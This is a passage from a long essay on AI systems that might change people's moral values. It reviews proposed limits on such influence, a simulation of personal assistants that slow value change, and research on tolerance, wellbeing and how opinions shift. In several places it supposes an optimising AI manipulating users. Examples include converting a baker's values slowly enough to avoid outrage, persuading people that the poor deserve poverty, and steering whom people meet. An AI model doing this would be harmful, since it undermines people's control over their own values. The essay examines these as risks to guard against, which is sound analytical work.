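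The first two tests, coherence and reflective endorsement, do little to protect moral values. Suppose a landlady needs the rent but thinks it wrong to evict tenants in winter. The system could resolve this conflict between her layers by finding her money or by persuading her that winter evictions are fine, and both would count as greater coherence. Reflective endorsement uses the same standpoint as final reward, so the baker passes once he is converted, as would a cult member who had been fully persuaded.

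The fourth limit would stop the system from lying to the baker. But it applies only to factual error, so the system could still change his preferences with true statements about what other bakers earn.

Most of the protection therefore has to come from bounded influence, which caps the distance from the baseline at each moment and sets a total budget for the whole period. Kanwal and Tran's formula for the cap measures how far the person's preferences are from the baseline, although they describe it as a limit on the speed of change. The cap would therefore stop a slow conversion as well as a sudden one. This is probably an advantage, since slow change is the obvious way for an optimiser to avoid outrage.

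The budget is harder to defend. It adds up the distance from the baseline at every step, so even a small lasting change eventually uses it up. If the system made a woman slightly more patient with her neighbours, and she stayed that way, it would have to undo the improvement or stop before the budget ran out. The formula also compares averages, so a system that was equally likely to make the baker more or less devout could score zero.

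Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open, suggesting minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They admit that how people would have been without any intervention is an inadequate baseline when the existing course of their preferences includes discrimination, addiction or violence. They also don't specify how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure distances between them or where to set the limits. Whether a change counts as reform or imposition would depend mostly on these choices.

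### The cost of an assistant that remembers

Even if designers stop a system from pushing people towards new values, it could still hold them back from changing their values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this in a computer simulation at Google DeepMind. They usually simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. They represent each person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space, with 40 dimensions shared by the whole society and 20 specific to local groups.

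The assistant models the person's values as a running average that gives more weight to recent ones. A point in the same space represents the values that best fit current conditions. This point drifts slowly and occasionally jumps, as it might after a new technology or an ecological crisis. At each step, a person's values move slightly at random and slightly towards their neighbours' values, the best-fitting point and the assistant's model of their values.

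The last of these pulls holds people back, since the model describes who they used to be. Tomašev and colleagues call its strength "alignment strength", although it measures how much the assistant influences its user. For one person facing steady drift, they derive how far behind the best-fitting point the person will settle. Measured in steps of drift, the lag is

(1/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*)

where *w* is how quickly the person learns from experience, *α* is the assistant's influence and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its model. With *w* at 0.05, someone whose assistant has no influence lags by 20 steps. With *α* and *λ* both at 0.1, the simulation's default settings, the lag doubles to 40. If the influence rises to 0.5 the lag reaches 120, but raising *λ* to 0.5 as well brings it back to 40. An assistant with a lot of influence therefore does less harm if it updates quickly.

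The simulations of sudden change gave similar results. The researchers measured how long people took to get back to 90% of their earlier score after conditions jumped. Recovery took longer as the assistants' influence grew, and much longer when strong influence was combined with slow updating. In one run with an extreme jump, people with weakly influential assistants recovered quickly, while those with strongly influential ones stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily. In the model, people judge an assistant by how well it agrees with them, so they don't notice when they and the assistant have both failed to keep up with the new conditions.

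This result follows partly from the assumption that the assistant can only pull people's values towards the past, so more influence can only make them slower to adapt. A real assistant might instead tell someone that conditions have changed. The result is best read as a warning about systems that serve a fixed or outdated picture of their users, as initial reward does.

The model also defines the best values as those that suit people's surroundings, which is awkward for a question about moral values. Tomašev and colleagues say that the score, which can represent happiness or successful coordination, rises as people's values come closer to this ideal. An optimiser that maximised the score in the invented town would steer the ten towards the values that the town rewards. The researchers say they are making no ethical claim and note that resisting one's society can be a moral necessity. Faster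 updating doesn't solve this problem, because an assistant that tracks its user closely will follow changes for the worse as well as changes for the better.

### Real change or instability?

An assistant that updates quickly must also determine whether a person's values have really changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested how steady people's moral answers are over a short period. Participants recruited through the online survey company Qualtrics chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patient descriptions covered eight features, including dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, past drinking, violent crimes and time on the waiting list.

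Each session contained 60 such choices, and people could take part in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were more evenly balanced. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. A person's models tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

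Keswani and colleagues then split people at the median on both measures. They found 147 people who were steady in both their answers and their models, 153 who were unsteady in both, and 104 who were steady in only one. The steadier people tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Those who were unsteady in both kept using many features and changing how much weight they gave each one.

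AI models trained on people's answers predicted the unsteady group less accurately than the steadiest group. The error rate was 0.16 higher with one type of model trained on each person separately, and 0.05 higher with a language model trained on everyone's answers together. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can always be right about someone who answers the same question in two ways. In three of the four sessions the researchers could test, predictions for the unsteady group also tended to get worse the further a question came after the training data.

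It is hard to say how much of this was moral change. The 6–20% figure combines repeats within a session with repeats across sessions, and few people revise their ethics during one questionnaire. Someone who relies on fewer features by the fourth session may have worked out what matters most or may be tired. The choices were hypothetical, the participants were not doctors, and two weeks is a short time for values to change. The study does establish that a system can't assume a changed answer reflects a changed value. It would often be following noise if it updated its picture of people after every new answer, but it would miss real changes if it ignored them all.

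Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't separate the two from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, had already called for a field devoted to such questions, "Preference Science". It would combine psychology, economics, philosophy, law and computer science to find out how AI systems change what people want. As a starting point, they describe how preferences, behaviour, abilities and surroundings affect one another. For example, people often come to like what they are used to doing, so a system designed only to change someone's behaviour may also change their preferences.

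They also want researchers to record two kinds of preference that ordinary measurements miss. Meta-preferences are preferences about what to prefer, such as a man's wish to be rid of his racist instincts. Preference-change preferences are about how one's preferences are changed, such as a willingness to be argued with but not tricked. Recording both would help with the cases the formulas could not handle. Diana may well say, when she is rested, that she wants her trainer to nudge her when she is tired, while Bob would say nothing similar about conspiracy theories. The prejudiced man might never have asked to lose his prejudice, but some men like him would.

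Franklin and colleagues don't think that meta-preferences should always take priority, and they warn against letting a weak one override a strong ordinary preference. A system could also change people's meta-preferences, as Zinke's helper did with the would-be pop star. Designers could guard against that by recording meta-preferences before the system starts and making it follow the record. But this would be initial reward again, applied to people's views about how they may change. If someone later wanted more freedom to change, the system would still hold them to what they had said years before.

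## Whether tolerance makes people better off

The case for tolerance depends on the assumption that intolerance does more to lower people's wellbeing than to raise it. Most of the careful research concerns gay and bisexual people in rich countries since about 2000, so the assumption is much better tested for them than for other minorities.

### People who face intolerance

Experiments provide strong evidence that intolerance deprives people of opportunities. In a study published in 2011, the sociologist András Tilcsik sent American employers 1,769 pairs of job applications from invented men. In each pair, one man had helped to run a gay student group and the other had helped to run a left-wing one. Employers invited 7.2% of the apparently gay men to interview, compared with 11.5% of the others.

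The effect of such treatment on people's health and happiness is harder to establish. A 2014 meta-analysis by Michael Schmitt and colleagues pooled 328 results from about 144,000 people and found a correlation of −0.23 between perceived discrimination and psychological wellbeing. But some of that correlation may arise because people who are already depressed notice more slights or remember them better.

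Researchers therefore also study conditions that no individual controls, such as laws and local opinion. They call the harmful ones structural stigma, which the National Academies' *Understanding the Well-Being of LGBTQI+ Populations* (2020) defines as social conditions, norms and policies that limit the opportunities and wellbeing of stigmatised people. The field's most striking finding has been retracted. In 2014 Mark Hatzenbuehler and colleagues reported that gay and bisexual Americans in highly prejudiced communities lived 12 years less on average than those in communities with little prejudice. Regnerus (2017), in *Is structural stigma's effect on the mortality of sexual minorities robust?*, could not reproduce the result. Retraction Watch's *Study claiming hate cuts 12 years off gay lives retracted* (2019) reports that an independent researcher hired by Hatzenbuehler's team found a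 coding error. Once the team corrected it, the association between prejudice and mortality in the full sample was no longer significant.

Same-sex marriage allows a better test, because American states legalised it at different times. Raifman, Moscoe and colleagues (2017), in *Difference-in-Differences Analysis of the Association Between State Same-Sex Marriage Policies*, used school surveys of 762,678 students to compare 32 states that had legalised it by the start of 2015 with 15 that had not. They took the change in states with a new law and subtracted the change over the same years in states without one, which removes the effect of lasting differences between states. Before legalisation, 8.6% of students reported attempting suicide in the past year. After it, the rate fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to the other states, though the estimate's range of uncertainty ran from almost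 nothing to 1.2 points. Among students who called themselves gay, lesbian, bisexual or unsure, it fell by 4.0 points from 28.5%. These students made up about an eighth of the total in 2015, so their fall would explain most of the overall change.

Anderson, Matsuzawa and Sabia (2019), in *Marriage Equality Laws and Youth Mental Health*, reproduced the larger figure and then tested how robust it was. Correcting the survey weights and margins of error made little difference. However, the original model assumed that other year-to-year changes affected gay and straight students equally. When they dropped that assumption and also let the effects of the other controls differ between the two groups, the fall shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Adding the 2017 survey turned the fall into a very small rise. They also found that more gay and bisexual students planned or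 seriously considered suicide after legalisation, particularly where a court had imposed it. They suggest that these students may have faced a backlash, or hoped for more acceptance than they got.

The criticism is convincing about the laws, but it weakens the case for tolerance less. Anderson and colleagues found that the estimate shrank mainly because the original model had left out nationwide changes, which they link to improving conditions for gay people. If attitudes were softening everywhere, a comparison between states would miss most of the benefit. Anderson and colleagues also accept that there is strong evidence of financial and health-related benefits for adult same-sex couples, who, for example, became more likely to have health insurance.

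Studies outside the United States look more favourable but are weaker. Kennedy, Genç and Owen (2021) compared youth suicide rates in 36 countries and estimated that legalising same-sex marriage was associated with a 17.9% fall. That seems too large, because sexual minorities accounted for only about a third of the students who attempted suicide in the American survey. If they also account for a third of deaths, and the laws helped nobody else, the laws would have had to prevent more than half of their suicides. *Effects of Same-Sex Marriage Legalization for Sexual Minority Men in Taiwan* (Huang and Liang, 2022) reports that 863 gay and bisexual men surveyed in the month of legalisation had fewer depressive symptoms 17 months later. But the law covered all of Taiwan, so there was no similar group without it for comparison, and some of the improvement may have been relief that a bitter public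 argument was over.

### Changing the minority instead

In the invented town, the system could convert the minority of ten instead of persuading the majority of ninety. Sexual orientation is not a moral value, but attempts to change it are the best-studied case of a minority trying to become like the majority.

Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues (2026), in *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination of the Impact of Self-Initiated Sexual Orientation*, followed 315 current and former Mormons from sexual minorities for two years. The team included conservatives and liberals, and registered its plans in advance. At the start, 43 participants were trying, or had tried within the past year, to reduce or remove their same-sex attractions through prayer, counselling or other means. Two years later, their attractions had changed no more than the other participants'. Both groups averaged just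 over 6 on a seven-point scale of same-sex attraction at the start and end.

It is less clear whether the attempt does harm. At the end, those who had been trying scored 7.8 for depression on a scale that runs to 27, while the others scored 5.9. Lefevor and colleagues take this as evidence that the effort was still affecting them. But the gap had been wider at the start, when the scores were 9.7 and 6.9, so unhappy people may be more likely to try. A combined test of the health measures found no significant difference after two years.

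Larger surveys raise the same problem. Meyer and Blosnich (2022), in *Absence of behavioral harm following non-efficacious sexual orientation change efforts*, report that in a nationally representative sample, people who had been through efforts to change their sexual orientation had twice the odds of ever having considered suicide as those who had not. Sullins (2022), in *Absence of Behavioral Harm Following Non-efficacious Sexual Orientation Change Efforts*, objects that such figures include distress from before the change efforts. He looked at people's current state instead and found no behavioural harm. Meyer and Blosnich consider his corrections flawed.

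Some people report that efforts to change their sexual orientation succeeded. In Sullins's *What Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Change* (2024), 23 of 72 men who had completed such efforts described a shift from mainly homosexual to mainly heterosexual attraction. The men were extremely religious, came from a convenience sample, and were describing their own pasts. In *Sex Differences in Reported Effectiveness and Psychosocial Effects* (2026), Sullins studied 183 people who all reported a change, so the study can't be used to estimate how often people fail to change.

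An optimiser would therefore have good reason not to try to change whom people are attracted to, because it would mostly fail. But it could still encourage gay people to hide their orientation. The evidence that hiding it harms them is fairly weak. John Pachankis and colleagues pooled 193 studies in 2020 and found a correlation of only about 0.13 between concealment and problems such as depression and anxiety.

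### People who disapprove

Much less research has examined whether intolerance makes intolerant people unhappy. In another 2014 study, Hatzenbuehler and two colleagues reported that heterosexual Americans with strong anti-gay prejudice had a 25% higher risk of death than those with less. The researchers adjusted for social class and self-rated health, but prejudiced people may differ in other ways that affect how long they live. The study also used the same survey and death records as the retracted one.

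An experiment by Elizabeth Page-Gould and colleagues (2008) is more useful for establishing cause. They had white and Latino students get to know a partner from their own group or the other one over several meetings. Among the more prejudiced students with a partner from the other group, levels of the stress hormone cortisol fell over the meetings. Friendship apparently eased their anxiety about meeting people they were wary of, but someone who never meets such people has less of that anxiety to begin with.

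Losing a prejudice can also bring new distress. *Attitudes Toward Gay Men and Lesbian Women Moderate Heterosexual Adults' Subjective Stress* found that the stress heterosexual people feel when they witness anti-gay prejudice depends on their own attitudes. The researchers had expected people with positive views of gay people to find it most stressful. For example, a woman who becomes fond of the gay couple next door will mind when her brother insults them.

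Disapproval can be enjoyable too. Jennifer Bosson and colleagues found in 2006 that strangers felt closer to each other after learning that they disliked the same person than after learning that they liked the same person. In the town, some of the ninety may have become friends because they both disapprove of the ten.

Some of the majority's fears seem to be mistaken. In *Same Sex Marriage and the Perceived Assault on Opposite Sex Marriage*, Dinno and Whitney (2013) examined American marriage rates from 1989 to 2009 and found that same-sex marriage had no significant effect on how many opposite-sex couples married. Learning this might reassure people who feared that same-sex marriage would harm the institution, but it would not reassure those who think that gay couples are sinning.

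The calculation for the town included an assumed loss of one unit of wellbeing from disapproval for each of the ninety people. These studies give no reason to prefer that figure to zero, and people who enjoy disapproving could gain wellbeing from it.

### Religious people, conservatives and strict communities

Surveys often find that people with stricter moral views are happier, the opposite of what we might expect if tolerance made people happier. The Pew Research Center reported in 2019 that 36% of actively religious Americans called themselves very happy, compared with 25% of those with no religion. In 2006, it found a similar gap between Republicans (45%) and Democrats (30%).

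Much of religious people's advantage in life satisfaction seems to come from having friends in their congregation. Chaeyoon Lim and Robert Putnam (2010) found that 33% of Americans who attended services every week and had three to five close friends in the congregation were extremely satisfied with their lives. Among weekly attenders with no close friends there, the figure was 19%, the same as for people who never went. This suggests people could keep the benefit while giving up their disapproval of outsiders.

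The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1994 that demanding rules keep out people who would enjoy a congregation's support without contributing to it, so strict churches have more committed members. If he is right, an optimiser that persuaded a church to relax its rules might weaken the friendships that made its members happy. However, a church can have strict rules about drink or dress without being hostile to anyone else. Surveys of members also miss people who were miserable and left, which makes strict communities look better than they are for the people born into them.

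Conservatives' advantage in reported happiness is harder to interpret. Jaime Napier and John Jost (2008) attributed part of it to conservatives being less troubled by inequality. An AI optimising for wellbeing could exploit this by persuading people that the poor deserve their poverty. Sean Wojcik and colleagues (2015) doubted that conservatives were happier at all. They found that conservatives generally rated themselves more favourably, while liberals used more positive language and smiled more genuinely in photographs.

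Strictness may also help up to a point. Jesse Harrington and colleagues (2015) compared 32 countries and found that both the strictest and the most permissive had lower happiness and more suicide than those in between. With so few countries, a handful of unusual ones could produce the pattern.

### Happier countries

The best-known evidence about whole societies comes from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their lives since 1981. *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (Inglehart, Foa and colleagues, 2008) found that happiness had risen in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data. It argues that economic growth, democracy and tolerance each make people feel freer to choose how to live, and that this feeling makes them happier. Its "tolerance" is closer to acceptance, since the survey asks questions such as whether homosexuality is ever justifiable.

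All three causes tend to occur together. HumanProgress' *global happiness is rising*, which summarises a later book by Ronald Inglehart, describes happiness as rising along with income, democracy and acceptance of racial, sexual and religious minorities. After the Franco dictatorship, for example, Spain became richer, freer and more accepting within a generation, and no regression on a few dozen countries can reliably separate the effects of such changes. Causation could also run the other way, since people who feel secure may find it easier to accept others. A cheerful person may also report more freedom than a gloomy neighbour who has the same choices.

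Later work has not settled whether tolerance makes people better off. The annual *World Happiness Report* explains differences in happiness between countries with six factors, which include income, social support and freedom to make life choices, but not tolerance. In its 2025 ranking, the United Arab Emirates, where sex between men is a crime, came 21st, slightly ahead of Britain and the United States.

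National averages are a poor way to detect benefits to a small minority. If 4% of a country's people are gay and acceptance raises their life satisfaction by one point on a ten-point scale, the national average rises by only 0.04 points, which a survey would probably miss. For acceptance to explain large differences between countries, it would have to work mostly by making the majority happier, and there is little direct evidence that it does.

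Women are numerous enough to affect an average, but their case complicates the optimistic view that tolerance makes people better off. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2009) found that American women's reported happiness had fallen since the 1970s, both absolutely and relative to men's, while their pay and opportunities improved. Perhaps women with more freedom came to judge their lives by a higher standard, as the women in Nussbaum's example did when they learned to see bad water as a wrong. An optimiser that relied on reported happiness might rate the old roles as better for women.

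### Diversity and trust

Tolerance may also make a place more diverse, if minorities move to where they are welcome. In 2007 Putnam reported on a survey of about 30,000 people in 41 American communities. In the more diverse ones, people trusted their neighbours less, including neighbours of their own race, and had fewer close friends. He expected the effect to fade over the long run as people formed broader identities.

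Maria Abascal and Delia Baldassarri re-analysed the same survey in 2015 and attributed most of the pattern to differences in who lived where. Black and Latino Americans reported less trust than white Americans wherever they lived, and they made up a larger share of the population in diverse places. Poverty and unstable housing explained part of the rest. But a meta-analysis of 87 studies by Peter Thisted Dinesen and colleagues (2020) found a very small negative relationship between diversity and trust on average, with a correlation of about −0.03. The relationship was strongest for trust in neighbours.

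These studies measure how diverse a place is, not how its residents treat one another. People in a diverse town can be hostile to each other, and those who live where everyone is alike may never have had to tolerate anyone. If diversity lowers trust a little, that could be a reason to encourage tolerance in places that are already diverse.

### Putting up with people and accepting them

A town can stop employers from rejecting applicants for being gay, and let gay couples marry, without changing what anyone thinks of gay people, so the evidence that these measures help adults supports strict tolerance. A different kind of study is needed to show that the ten would gain still more from full acceptance.

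Caitlin Ryan and colleagues (2009) surveyed 224 gay, lesbian and bisexual young adults and found that those whose families had strongly rejected them as teenagers were 8.4 times as likely to have attempted suicide as those who had met little or no rejection. But the survey asked what parents had done, such as keeping a son away from his gay friends, so it can't show how children fare when their parents disapprove but stay kind. The psychologist Maykel Verkuyten and colleagues (2020) argued that being merely tolerated can hurt people, because they know that others still disapprove of them. This seems plausible, especially within a family, though it probably matters less between strangers.

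Once the hostility in the town has stopped, the case for persuading the ninety depends on how much harm their remaining disapproval does. The research gives some reason to think this disapproval hurts the ten, but very little reason to think it hurts the ninety themselves.

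## How people's moral views change

In the invented town, the system's choice between persuading the ninety and converting the ten depended on how hard it is to change someone's mind, and the example assumed a figure for this. Psychologists and political scientists have measured how much ordinary influence changes people's views and how long the change lasts, mostly in studies that didn't involve AI.

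### Going along with the group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people will often give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line if everyone before them has given it. In 2013 Payel Kundu and Denise Cummins repeated his set-up with moral dilemmas, placing a few dozen students, one at a time, among actors who had agreed to give unusual answers. The students were harsher on acceptable actions that the actors condemned and more lenient on unacceptable actions that the actors approved of.

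People don't follow every majority. In 2017 Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets found that people moved towards a majority that refused to sacrifice one person to save several, but not towards a majority that was willing to make the sacrifice. In 2012 Nicholas Aramovich and colleagues put opponents of torture in a group that seemed to favour it. Those who held their view as a strong moral conviction moved less towards the group's view than the others did, both in public and in private.

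All of these people answered soon after hearing from the group. In *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (2014), Yi Huang, Keith Kendrick and Rongjun Yu tested how long such an effect lasts, though on a matter of taste. *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Chinese students rated the attractiveness of 280 women's faces on an eight-point scale. After each rating, they saw what the researchers claimed was the average from 200 other students. They rated the faces again one, three or seven days later, or after three months. The group's opinion affected their ratings for up to three days, but no longer. The researchers concluded that the students had briefly changed their minds, since someone who was only being polite would have no reason to keep it up for days. *An opinion due to social conformity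 lasts only a few days* (Bownds, 2014) says that 22 students took part, which is too few to put much weight on the exact figure of three days.

Someone who has opposed torture for years probably yields less to group opinion than someone rating a stranger's face. But real groups express their opinions repeatedly. A man who moves to a strict village hears its views every day, so an effect that would otherwise fade in three days persists. He changes his views because he wants to belong, and he may go back to his old opinions if he leaves, just as a woman who gave up meat only because of her employer's canteen might eat it again after changing jobs.

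### Getting to know people

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that prejudice falls when members of different groups meet as equals, work towards a common goal and have the authorities' support. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp tested this in 2006 by pooling 515 studies of more than 250,000 people in 38 countries. They found a correlation of about −0.21 between contact and prejudice. Allport's conditions strengthened the effect, but contact usually reduced prejudice even without them.

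Part of a correlation like this could arise because prejudiced people avoid the groups they dislike. In 2019, Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues therefore looked for studies that had assigned people to contact at random and had measured the result at least a day later. They found only 27. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, so a typical person who had the contact ended up less prejudiced than about 65% of those who hadn't. The effect was clearly weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice, and none of the studies of such prejudice involved adults over 25.

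Salma Mousa's experiment in northern Iraq, published in 2020, is one of the most demanding tests of contact between groups. She organised an amateur football league for Christians displaced by Islamic State and randomly assigned 51 Christian teams to receive either extra Christian players or Muslim ones. Each team played together for about two months. Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. But they were not noticeably more willing to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or go to a mixed social event, and their general opinions of Muslims did not consistently improve.

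Familiarity seems to have made the players comfortable with the Muslims they met through football, and this lasted for months. It did much less to change their view of Muslims as a group. If an optimiser arranged plenty of joint football to get the ninety to accept the ten, each of the ninety might come to accept one of the ten without changing their view of the group.

### Stories on the doorstep

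The most famous study of persuasion about gay rights was fabricated. In 2014 *Science* published the study, which claimed that a single conversation with a gay canvasser had turned opponents of same-sex marriage into supporters for most of a year. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and a colleague tried to build on the work, found signs that the data were invented, and made them public. *Science* retracted the paper in 2015.

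Broockman and Kalla tested deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judging, asks voters to recall a time when others treated them badly for being different, and invites them to compare that with what transgender people go through. In Miami, 56 canvassers visited 501 voters and talked to half of them for about ten minutes about transgender people and to the other half about recycling. On a scale from 0 to 100, voters who had the conversation about transgender people felt roughly 10 points warmer towards them than the other voters did, and the difference was still there three months later. The conversations also worked when the canvasser was not transgender.

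This is a large effect for ten minutes, though the voters may have been unusually willing to listen. The researchers had written to about 68,000 people, and the 501 were those who completed a survey and later opened the door. Kalla and Broockman's later experiments, published in 2020, involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. The effects again lasted for months but were much smaller. For example, views of unauthorised immigrants improved by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. In one of these experiments, canvassers who only made arguments, without exchanging personal stories, had no detectable effect.

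### Argument in the classroom

Argument was more effective in a study of philosophy students at the University of California, Riverside. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to a class on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and attended a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

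The researchers also checked what food 495 of the students bought with their campus cards. Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the other. A second study with 730 students found a similar fall, and also watching footage of factory farms made no detectable difference.

These receipts covered only the following weeks, but an experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues suggests that such effects can last longer. Students who heard one talk about how eating meat affects the climate and their health bought about 9% less meat, and the effect had not faded after three years. But the talk may have changed their beliefs about meat rather than their values.

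Argument worked in the classroom but not on the doorstep, perhaps because the students had a reading and nearly an hour of discussion. Many had also probably never thought much about factory farming, whereas most voters already have opinions about immigration. The students may also have been influenced by seeing which view their teacher took seriously and hearing their classmates being won over. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say it remains unclear which part of the teaching made the difference. Even if it was the argument, it didn't move most students, and the meat group still bought meat in almost half of its larger purchases.

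### Learning from experience

The psychologist Fiery Cushman offers an explanation of why experience and argument work so differently. In a 2013 paper, he applied two kinds of reinforcement learning to human morality. In one, people picture what an action will lead to and judge it by the result. In the other, they attach a value directly to the action, based on how it turned out before, and feel drawn to it or repelled by it without picturing any consequences.

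The direct value changes by a simple rule:

new value = old value + *α* × (outcome − old value)

The outcome is how good or bad the latest experience was, and *α* is the learning rate. Suppose a woman feels −10 about spending time with the gay couple next door, but every dinner with them is worth 5. If *α* is 0.1, her feeling rises to −8.5 after one dinner and is about neutral after ten. If she turns down every invitation, it stays at −10 because she has no new experience to correct it. The rule suggests why contact can reduce prejudice, and why prejudice can last so long among people who avoid contact.

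In 2012 Cushman and colleagues found some evidence for values attached directly to actions. They asked people to act out violence, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter or smashing a lifelike doll against a table. People showed more physical signs of stress when they did this than when they watched someone else do it. They knew that nobody would get hurt, so the action itself seems to have disturbed them. Someone may likewise accept an argument that eating meat is wrong, or that a neighbour's marriage is fine, and still feel as they did before.

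When people learn values from experience, an outcome that other people reward can teach them in the same way as a good outcome. A boy whose friends laugh whenever he mocks a foreign classmate learns to value mockery the same way another boy learns to value kindness. The philosopher Peter Railton is more hopeful about moral learning, because empathy gives people some feedback about how their actions affect others, whatever their friends say. This will help the boy only if he notices how his classmate feels. An AI system that influenced whom people met and who praised them would also influence what they learned to value, without needing to present a moral argument.

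### Changing minds and changing generations

A society's moral views can shift even if no adult changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Sociologists call this cohort replacement.

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two accounts of what happens when someone answers the same question every few years. In the first, called active updating, each answer starts from the previous one, so anything that changes a person's mind has a lasting effect. In the second, people have settled dispositions, and although they may answer differently after a bad week or a striking news story, they return to the same baseline.

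Three answers from the same person are enough to tell these accounts apart. If people really update, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does, because it includes whatever has changed since. If they only vary around a baseline, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey used the formula

predicted third answer = *a* + *β* × [*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer]

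where *a* is a constant, *β* measures how predictable people's answers are, and *φ* is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. A *φ* of 0.5 means that nobody is making lasting changes, and higher values mean that somebody is.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over four years, in panels that ran between 2006 and 2014. Answers to about 40% of the questions showed no sign of updating, and most values of *φ* were between 0.5 and 0.6.

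One of the questions was whether a woman pregnant by rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all the changes had been temporary, about half of those people (129) would have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This probably underestimates lasting change. If everyone who really changed kept their new answer, and half of the others repeated theirs by chance, it would take 37 real changes to produce the 147 repeated answers, which is still only 1.6% of the sample.

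By their count, the share of people who made a lasting change was below 1% on most questions and never above 5%. Where updating differed by age, it was usually more common among people aged 30 or under. Most views about gender, race and family seemed settled by the time people were old enough to be surveyed. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied a different statistical method to the same questions, treating each panel separately. Settled dispositions fitted the answers better in 71% of 536 cases, updating fitted better in 16%, and the rest were unclear. The only three questions that favoured updating in every panel were about reading newspapers, owning a gun and going to bars.

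These results don't show that adults' moral views are fixed. The 2020 formula ignores any shift that moves everyone by the same amount, so it could miss a general drift in opinion. Four years is also a short time. If 1% of people changed their minds every two years, always in the same direction, opinion would shift by 10 percentage points in twenty years. Philipp Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses surveys that followed people for much longer. Across 428 measures from five countries, it finds strong evidence that people change lastingly as they go through life, although these changes are small compared with the differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 610 questions, likewise finds that change within people is common but accounts for little of the variation in their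 answers.

### Attitudes to gay people

Attitudes to gay people are the main exception to this slow pace. Kiley and Vaisey found updating on all six of their questions about gay rights. American opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted a great deal in those years, but mostly through cohort replacement.

*A psychological account of the unique decline in anti-gay attitudes* (Kumar, Kodipady and Young, 2023) uses Pew Research Center polls to show how widespread the change was. The table gives the share of Americans in various groups who favoured same-sex marriage.

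| Group | Around 2001 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 35% | 61% |
| Silent Generation | 21% | 45% |
| Baby Boomers | 32% | 51% |
| Generation X | 49% | 58% |
| Millennials | 51% | 74% |
| Democrats | 45% | 75% |
| Republicans | 23% | 44% |
| White evangelical Protestants | 13% | 29% |

Cohort replacement can't account for all of this rise. Assuming that 2% of adults died and were replaced by new ones each year is generous. At that rate, if nobody had changed their mind, and those who died had all held the views of the Silent Generation and the newcomers those of Millennials, support would have risen by 0.6 points a year. That is about 11 points over 18 years, but support rose by 26. It also more than doubled within the Silent Generation, whose youngest members were in their seventies by 2019.

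Kumar and colleagues explain the shift through two psychological mechanisms, one of which is personal connection. Gay people are born into every kind of family, and they can hide their orientation. A prejudiced father may therefore love his daughter for twenty years before he learns that she is gay, whereas a racist rarely gets that close to someone of another race. By then he already thinks well of her, and he starts to notice how others treat her. He may then reason that if nothing is wrong with her, nothing is wrong with gay strangers either. In Cushman's terms, he has had thousands of good experiences with a gay person whom he would otherwise have avoided.

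The father can also resist this step by deciding that his daughter is unlike other gay people. Psychologists call this subtyping, and it could explain why the footballers in Mousa's study warmed to their Muslim teammates more than to Muslims in general.

The other mechanism is the belief that people are born gay. Those who believe this tend to conclude that gay people didn't choose their orientation and can't change it, so it makes no sense to blame them. In experiments, giving people genetic explanations of sexual orientation has increased their support for gay rights. The same kind of thinking seems to do harm in other cases, because people who think that differences between races or sexes are inborn are more likely to see inequality between these groups as natural.

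Gay people have always had families, so the timing of the change also needs explaining. Kumar and colleagues point to the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, which forced many gay men to come out to their families, and to the growth of gay communities in large cities, where people could live openly. Each person who came out changed a few minds, which made it easier for the next person to do so. As evidence, they cite a finding that anti-gay attitudes declined more in states with higher rates of AIDS.

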